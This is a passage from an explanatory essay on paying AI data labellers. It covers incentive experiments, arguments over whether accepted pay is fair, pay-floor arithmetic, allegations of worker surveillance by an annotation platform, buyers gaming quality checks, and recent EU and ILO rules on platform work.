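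Workers paid by the minute worked carefully, although in the standard model they have no reason to do more than stay active enough to keep the session open. They may have done so because they feared rejection or wanted to do a good job. They were inactive for 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for the other groups. The buyer ended any session after three minutes of inactivity, so some of their good behaviour may have depended on monitoring.

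Lazear's well-known 2000 study of long-term employees, however, found that the windscreen company Safelite became 44% more productive when it switched from hourly wages to payment per installation. But the company also discouraged rushed work, and a badly fitted windscreen is easier to notice than a careless comparison of two chatbot answers.

No session in the planet experiment lasted more than an hour, and each worker could take part only once. That is very different from labelling for 29 hours a week on a project that lasts months. Long-term labellers get tired, learn to recognise the checks and find out how often the buyer rejects work. They also have future income to lose, which could make them more careful, or less willing to report that a guideline is wrong. The experiments can't show which of these effects is strongest, or whether a bonus that works in the first hour would still work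 months later.

These experiments are also a weak guide to how pay affects preference labels. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved performance all relied on objective ways to review the work. Workers have a reason to look for more spelling mistakes if they know the buyer can count the ones they missed. When the buyer can't tell a careless preference from an unusual one, higher pay may have much less effect.

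The more recent experiments leave this question open. In 2026, Herbst varied pay for typing, not labelling. *When Thinking Pays Off* compared bonuses for decisions made with AI help. Liu and colleagues used preference labels but did not vary the pay. To separate the effects of the hourly rate and the quality bonus on long-term labellers, a buyer would have to vary the two independently and at random, then follow the same people for months, including those who quit.

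## Whether pay that labellers accept is fair

Pay that meets individual rationality (IR) leaves labellers expecting to do at least as well as they would by refusing. It is tempting to conclude that such pay must be fair. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. Labellers accept the work freely.
2. The labeller and the buyer both gain.
3. If people accept a deal freely and both sides gain, its terms are fair.
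4. Therefore the pay is fair.

IR supports the first two premises less well than it seems to. The third is a moral claim that most philosophers who write about exploitation reject.

### Whether labellers accept freely

A lack of good alternatives doesn't by itself make a choice unfree. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* shaped much of the modern debate, argued that a patient who agrees to an operation because they would otherwise die gives valid consent, even though they have no acceptable alternative. On this view, a proposal is coercive only if it threatens to leave someone worse off than they are entitled to be. Offering $12 an hour to a labeller whose best alternative is worth $3 doesn't threaten that.

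Platforms can make real threats, though. Suppose a labeller has $1,000 in unpaid earnings, and the platform tells them to accept a lower rate or lose the balance. The labeller has already earned that money, so their agreement is weak evidence that the new rate is fair. IR still holds because accepting leaves the labeller better off than refusing, and IR doesn't take into account that the platform made refusing worse.

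People also need to know what they are accepting. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a report accusing Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. A labeller who accepts a promised $18 an hour and ends up with $10 has not agreed to work for $10. If they stay after finding out, they probably prefer the job to leaving, but by then they may have spent days on unpaid tests and training.

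### Whether both sides gain

Pay can satisfy individual rationality (IR) even if the labeller gains nothing from taking the job. In the worked example, a labeller paid a flat $12 an hour for careful work is exactly as well off as if they had refused, and the buyer keeps the whole benefit.

Labellers can also wrongly expect to gain from the work. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day in Kenya, then worked a second job writing the messages of AI sex bots. After months he had insomnia, post-traumatic stress and difficulty being intimate with his wife, and he eventually quit. He presumably expected to gain when he accepted the work.

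An experiment with factory jobs provides evidence of such misjudgements. In a study published in 2018, Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon randomly offered jobs to some of nearly 1,000 applicants in Ethiopia. Most of those who took the jobs quit within months. After a year, the offer had not raised average income, but it had increased health problems. A labeller can usually leave more easily than a factory worker, which limits the losses from a bad choice, but harm from disturbing material may continue after they leave.

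The deal can also affect third parties. When a writer teaches a chatbot to write, both other writers and the labeller may lose work and have worse outside options. No single labeller can prevent this by refusing, so each may gain from accepting even if labellers as a group lose.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

A deal can seem unfair even when both sides gain. In a standard example, a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a snowstorm and charges ten times the usual price. The motorist gladly pays, and both are better off, but most people think the driver has taken unfair advantage. Wertheimer calls this mutually advantageous exploitation, and it is wrong because of how the two sides divide the gain.

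IR barely limits how the buyer and labeller divide the gains. Suppose an hour of careful labels is worth $30 to the buyer, the labeller needs at least $12 to be no worse off, and the buyer can see the labeller's effort. Any wage between $12 and $30 then leaves neither side worse off. Where pay falls in that range depends on bargaining power.

Under Wertheimer's test, a price is fair if informed people would pay it in a competitive market, where nobody can profit from another person's emergency. Buyers who use their wage-setting power to hold pay far below the value of the work therefore pay unfairly, even though labellers accept. But very low pay can also pass the test. In the auction example with 100 bidders, competition pushed pay down to $3.36 an hour. Some bidders were poor, but none faced a special emergency.

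Matt Zwolinski defends deals like these in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). He argues that a worker's choice deserves respect as an exercise of autonomy and is good evidence of what the worker prefers. Outsiders who remove the option override that choice and leave the worker with something worse. He also relies on what Wertheimer called the non-worseness claim. On this claim, if a company may hire nobody in Nairobi, it cannot be worse to hire people there at $2 an hour when they prefer that to nothing.

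One reply is that an act can be wrong even though it is better for everyone affected than another act that would have been permissible. Joe Horton's 2017 example involves two children in a collapsing building. A passer-by can save one child or both, but will lose both arms either way. Nobody has to make that sacrifice, so doing nothing is permissible. But a passer-by who has decided to make it and then saves only one child acts wrongly. Similarly, a company might be free not to hire anyone and still owe fair terms to the people it does hire. The analogy is imperfect, because saving the second child requires no further sacrifice, whereas a higher wage costs the buyer money. Still, the example shows that the non-worseness claim needs its own argument.

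Jeremy Snyder argues that hiring creates such a duty. In his view, everyone has a general duty to help people in need, but can usually choose whom to help. An employer has a more specific duty to workers who depend on it for their living, and this includes paying them enough for a decent life. This argument fits a labeller who works 29 hours a week for one platform much better than someone who does five-minute tasks for 20 different buyers.

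Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploiting people means using power over them to enrich yourself, whatever the price. On this view, a platform that can close an account without explanation would wrong its labellers even if it paid them $50 an hour.

Zwolinski's argument from choice also faces a problem that John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. Mill imagined workers who would all prefer a nine-hour day if it paid nearly the same as ten hours. Each still works ten hours, because anyone who stops early alone loses an hour's pay. Labellers could be in the same position if each accepts $12 because someone else will if they don't, though most might vote for a rule that nobody may work for less than $15. So accepting $12 shows only that a labeller prefers it to having no work.

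The third premise therefore looks false. But it doesn't follow that anyone should ban the deal, since banning an unfair deal can hurt the person it is unfair to.

### The case for low pay that beats the alternatives

Suppose a person's best alternative is worth $1 an hour. Labelling would pay $5 an hour, of which $2 would make up for the effort, leaving them $3, three times as much. The labels are worth $6 an hour to the buyer. If the law sets a floor of $15, the buyer won't hire this person, who goes back to $1. The people who lose work this way are likely to be those with the worst alternatives, because they were the ones willing to work for so little.

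Low-paid work can also raise pay over time. A second buyer who wants the same labellers has to offer more than the first, so each new buyer improves labellers' outside options. Online work also reaches people whom local employers would not, and nobody has to emigrate for it. Buyers of labels can often use AI instead, so a large pay rise is riskier than in an industry that needs people.

This is a strong case for letting people take such work. How far it counts against higher pay depends on the buyer's margin. A buyer who gets $6 of value from a $5 wage could raise it by at most $1 without losing money, but one who gets $30 from a $12 wage could pay the same person $15 and still gain. Koebler contrasts the high valuations of AI companies with Kenyan labellers who often earn a few dollars a day. A high valuation makes it harder to argue that developers could not pay more, though it does not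 prove that any particular batch of labels is worth much more than it costs.

### Standards of fair pay

If acceptance doesn't settle whether pay is fair, other criteria are needed. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) note that appropriate pay for crowd work depends on the quality of the output, the time the work takes, the worker's expertise and local living standards. These criteria can lead to quite different rates.

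The IR floor is the least demanding standard, and under it, people with the fewest alternatives are paid least. If a labeller in Ohio has a floor of $12 an hour and a labeller in Nairobi has a floor of $4, paying each their floor gives the Ohio labeller three times as much for identical work.

A minimum or living wage is based on what people need. It has the advantage of not falling when a labeller becomes more desperate, but it doesn't reflect how much the work is worth. It also covers only the hours that count as work, so a minimum of $15 an hour that leaves out waiting and tests may amount to $10 an hour.

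Equal pay for equal work would give both labellers the same rate, because the buyer gets the same labels from each and they add the same value to the finished model. But $12 buys far more in Nairobi than in Ohio, so equal dollars would leave the two with unequal standards of living. A common rate would also remove one of the buyer's main reasons to hire in Kenya. Paying each labeller the same multiple of a local living wage would preserve that reason, but the two would earn different dollar amounts for identical work.

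AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on a black market in European accounts for AI training, where advertisements offer ready-made accounts and tools such as proxies, which hide a user's location. The buyers may want higher rates or access to projects that are closed to their country. Either way, where they live limits what they can earn, whatever their skill.

Pay by contribution depends on how much each person's labels add. Wang and Ipeirotis (2013), in *A Framework for Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing*, describe such a scheme, developed with Foster Provost. The buyer first estimates each labeller's error rate and corrects for consistent biases. A labeller who always rates one step too harshly still provides useful information, because the buyer can shift the ratings back. The buyer then works out how many of each labeller's labels are needed to replace one reliable label,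 and sets the price accordingly.

Suppose a label from someone who is 90% accurate is worth 30 cents. A majority vote among three people who are each 80% accurate is right 89.6% of the time, so their three labels together are worth about the same. Each of the three therefore earns 10 cents a label.

At first, the buyer doesn't know how good a labeller is, so the scheme pays only what the buyer is confident the work is worth and withholds the rest. Once there is enough evidence of better quality, the buyer raises the rate and pays the difference on past labels. The rate rarely has to fall, which matters because workers may see a pay cut as a punishment. In simulations, quality-based pay led to more effort and higher profits than uniform pay.

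The drawback for labellers is that they have to wait for most of their pay. Telling a labeller who is 90% accurate from one who is 80% accurate with reasonable confidence takes about 110 checks, or 18 hours at six checks an hour. During that time, an accurate labeller who does 60 items an hour receives $6 an hour instead of $18, and the buyer holds back more than $200. A labeller who has to leave early may never receive that money unless the buyer agrees to pay it out.

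Contribution also differs from effort. The 80% labeller may work just as hard but earns only $6 an hour, half the floor in the worked example. A labeller who gets harder items will look less accurate unless the buyer adjusts for difficulty. A buyer who pays by contribution therefore needs to set a separate minimum if the pay is also to meet labellers' needs.

### What a $15 floor would cost

Suppose the law or a buyer's own policy sets a minimum of $15 an hour, or $0.25 an item. The bonus contract with one item in ten checked meets this minimum on average, because a careful labeller expects to earn $20.25 an hour. Pay would fall below $15 in about one hour out of five, but the hourly average over a 29-hour week would almost never do so.

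That average applies only to careful labellers. Someone who guesses expects $11.25, and a minimum wage normally covers people who work badly as well as those who work well. The buyer could guarantee everyone a base of $15 and pay the same bonuses on top, or could top up pay to $15 in any hour when bonuses fall short:

| How the floor works | Expected hourly pay for careful work | Expected hourly pay for guessing | Reward for $9 of effort |
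|---|---|---|---|
| Met on average by careful labellers | $20.25 | $11.25 | $9.00 |
| $15 base plus the same bonuses | $35.25 | $26.25 | $9.00 |
| Top-up to $15 in each hour | $21.42 | $16.13 | $5.29 |
| The same top-up, with the bonus raised from $3.75 to $4.91 | $27.12 | $18.12 | $9.00 |

The guaranteed base preserves the incentive but costs the buyer $35.25 an hour. The top-up looks much cheaper, but it mostly goes to people who guess, so careful work is no longer worth the effort. Restoring incentive compatibility takes a larger bonus, which brings the cost to about $27 an hour. Calculating the top-up weekly instead of hourly doesn't help, because a guesser would still collect about $15 an hour.

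If labellers are sure of $15 whatever their results, a careful one has to expect at least $24, the guarantee plus the $9 cost of effort. Pooled checks come close to that minimum. With the rule that pays one bonus for eight right answers out of ten, a base of $25 per 100 items brings expected pay to $24.56 an hour. (The temptation to guess on a few items remains.)

Motivating labellers with the prospect of continued work costs even less. In the earlier ten-week example, the threat of removal made careful work worthwhile at a flat $14, so a flat $15 meets both the floor and IC. But if every platform pays $15 and a removed labeller can start elsewhere the next day, their outside option rises to $6 and the wage has to be $17. On short projects it has to be much higher.

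Some labellers would lose work under a pay floor. Each right answer beyond what coin flips would supply costs the buyer 50 cents at $12 an hour, about 63 cents at $15 and $1.02 at $24.56. Buyers who value these extra answers at less than they cost will stop buying them. The least accurate labellers are the most likely to lose work. At $15 an hour, someone who is right 80% of the time when careful supplies 18 extra right answers an hour instead of 24, so each costs 83 cents. A higher rate also attracts more applicants, and buyers may pick those with the best credentials over those who need the work most. If the floor applies in only one country, buyers can move online work to another.

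But a wage floor can also increase employment when buyers have the power to set wages. Suppose the buyer can see effort, careful work is worth $20 an hour to the buyer, and a 1% rise in pay brings in 1.4% more labour. The most profitable wage is then $11.67, slightly less than the labeller in the worked example would accept. A $15 floor would bring in about 42% more hours, including this labeller's, and the buyer would still make $5 on each hour. If the work were worth only $14 an hour, the same floor would eliminate the job.

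### Careful labellers who fail by chance

Even well-paid labellers can have reason to object to how the buyer judges them. Suppose 900 of a platform's 1,000 labellers work carefully and 100 guess, and the platform removes anyone who gets fewer than eight of ten checked items right. It will remove about 95 guessers and 63 careful labellers, so about four in ten of the people it removes will have done nothing wrong.

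A second test fixes most of this. If the platform checks ten more items for each of the 158 people who failed and removes only those who fail again, it removes about 89 guessers and four careful labellers. This adds about 1,580 checks to the original 10,000.

The second test can even save the buyer money, because careful work protects a labeller's job better. With a weekly review and a project likely to last about ten weeks, the lowest wage that makes care worthwhile falls from $13.86 to $13.17 an hour. That saves $20 per labeller over a 29-hour week. A careful labeller needs a second test in about 7% of weeks, so at $10 a check the extra cost averages $7 a week.

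Labellers can also fail a test for reasons other than chance. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of US data workers, and a labeller who doesn't understand the standard can fail it repeatedly however hard they try. The buyer's answer key may also be wrong, and a second test that uses the same key will then repeat the mistake. Labellers can point out an error in the key only if the buyer tells them which items they missed and why.

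Buyers have a legitimate reason to hesitate before showing someone a gold question, since that person and anyone they tell will then recognise it. If a new gold question costs $10 to prepare, explaining three mistakes costs $30. Buyers can reasonably decline to publish the whole answer key, but saving $30 is a poor reason to close the account of someone who is owed hundreds of dollars without telling them what they got wrong.

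### Surveillance

A buyer who can watch labellers work needs to rely less on bonuses. Better monitoring can therefore take away labellers' economic rent, as sentinel items do, and it can also take away their privacy.

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data from the more than 900,000 freelancers on its Outlier platform, and of requiring workers to go through an invasive biometric check to earn money. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab, a platform labour research group that worked with noyb, argues that people would consider such surveillance unacceptable in any other form of employment in the EU.

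*Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that follow workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints also allege that the site ran tracking tools from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook while people worked, and that Scale AI never answered workers' requests for their own data. The company calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and says it discloses its practices and requires contributors to consent to them. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo wrote.

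If the allegations are true, each practice needs its own justification. Recording mouse movements is somewhat relevant to checking effort, although it can't show whether a person is thinking. Identity checks address the real problem of people selling accounts, but that doesn't justify making a worker repeat them without giving a reason. Telling an advertising company who is working on the platform does not improve label quality.

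Consent does not settle whether recording labellers' sessions is fair, any more than it settles whether their pay is. A labeller who clicks "agree" because the alternative is no work has shown that the job is worth more to them than the privacy they think they are giving up. If they don't know that someone can replay their whole session, they have underestimated how much privacy that is.

### A buyer who gains by rejecting good work

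IC usually concerns the labeller's behaviour, but the buyer often both judges the work and pays for it, and so has a reason to judge it harshly. Under the $3.75 bonus, a buyer who secretly marks one in four right answers as wrong saves $5.06 an hour. A careful labeller still expects $15.19 an hour, which is above the $12 floor, so they have no reason to quit. Because the checks are secret, they may attribute the lower pay to bad luck.

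If labellers work out what is happening, they no longer have enough incentive to be careful. The expected difference in pay between careful work and guessing falls from $9 to $6.75 an hour, which is less than the cost of effort. A buyer who wants good labels next month therefore has some reason to be honest, but a buyer with a short project and a steady supply of new recruits has much less.

The buyer can also lower pay without lying. Suppose it promises to check one item in ten and then checks mostly hard ones, on which a careful labeller is right 80% of the time. Expected pay falls from $20.25 to $18. The buyer has followed the announced formula and changed only the choice of items to check, which the formula left open.

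*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in proposals for paying authors whose books help train language models. Under these proposals, a neutral third party estimates which training texts most influenced each of a model's outputs, and their authors share the payment. The developer can't alter the books or the measuring method, but it controls how it trains the model.

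The two methods they tested, TRAK and LoGra, use gradients, which indicate how much the model would have to change to fit a text better. Texts that a model has learned well have small gradients, so they tend to get less credit. A developer can therefore lower the authors' share by training further on their books, and raise the share of texts that cost nothing by making the model partly unlearn them.

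Keating and colleagues trained a small model on 20 out-of-copyright books and treated 15 of them as if their authors were owed money. Before the extra training, those authors received 72 cents of each dollar. Afterwards, their share was 62.5% lower under TRAK and 16.7% lower under LoGra. An AI judge recognised the books' styles in the model's output more often after the extra training, which the researchers take as evidence that the developer was still getting value from the authors.

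That evidence is mixed. The largest cut in pay came with a large drop in the model's accuracy at predicting the next word in the authors' books, from 68% to 48%. Extra training without any unlearning cut the authors' pay by only 9.1% under TRAK, with accuracy at about 61%. The results may also differ for large commercial models. But labellers face the same basic problem, because an honest referee and a fixed formula don't guarantee fair pay if the buyer controls what the referee measures.

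Buyers can make their judgements more credible by recording the answer key with a third party before work starts, letting an independent reviewer decide disputes, or agreeing not to use labels they refuse to pay for. They can also fix total pay in advance, an idea James Malcomson analysed for firms in 1984. With 100 labellers, the buyer would put $2,025 an hour into a pool and divide it according to the results of the checks. Marking a right answer wrong would then move money from one labeller to another without saving the buyer anything. But labellers would compete for shares, and if they all became careless together, they would still split the full $2,025.

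Reputation can also help. On Mechanical Turk, buyers could refuse to pay and still keep the work, so Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a site where workers reviewed buyers. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) found that working for buyers with good ratings paid 40% more per hour, because tasks took less time and buyers rejected less work. In a separate experiment, a good reputation also let buyers get work done faster, without loss of quality.

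### What labellers ask for

Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026. Koebler reports that the association's members want better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to draconian non-disclosure agreements.

Only the demand for better pay fits easily into a payment formula, but the other demands also affect the two conditions. Mental health care reduces the harm the work does to labellers, which they may not be able to estimate in advance. Non-disclosure agreements can stop labellers from comparing rates or warning each other about buyers who reject good work. Without that information, labellers are less able to move to a better buyer, which gives buyers more power to set pay.

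In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany have studied their own workplaces with their colleagues, choosing the questions and the form of the results. People who choose to take part may have stronger views than their colleagues, so the project can't show how common a problem is. But participants can identify burdens of the work that an outside economist would not think to put in the model.

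Labellers who organise can also bargain for a larger share of the gain. If the labels are worth $30 an hour to a buyer and the floor is $12, the buyer can turn down one person who asks for $20, but would lose money by turning down everyone. Organising works best when labellers are hard to replace. A union in one country has less bargaining power over simple online tasks that people elsewhere can do as well.

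### The law in December 2026

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere.

The directive requires countries to presume that someone is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work. A platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The directive sets no pay rate, but a labeller who counts as an employee gets the protection of national employment law, including any minimum wage. The same $6 an hour could therefore be illegal for an employee and legal for a labeller who is genuinely self-employed.

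The directive's rules on automated decisions also protect the self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision and for refusing to pay for work. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting personal data while they are not working. None of these rules sets a standard for how accurate a check must be, so a platform could explain an eight-out-of-ten rule clearly and still remove careful workers by chance.

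The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted its first convention on platform work, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says that the convention explicitly covers online work such as data labelling, and that it addresses pay and management by algorithm, among other subjects. Governments must take measures to classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they do the work and how they are paid. Other protections, including collective bargaining and a safe and healthy working environment, apply whatever a worker's status. For labellers who spend their days looking at violent or sexual material, the right to a healthy workplace may matter as much as the rules on pay.

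The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally come into force a year after the second ratification, so this one could not take effect before June 2027. Until it takes effect in Kenya, a labeller in Nairobi has to rely on Kenyan law, the terms of their contract and whatever their association can negotiate.
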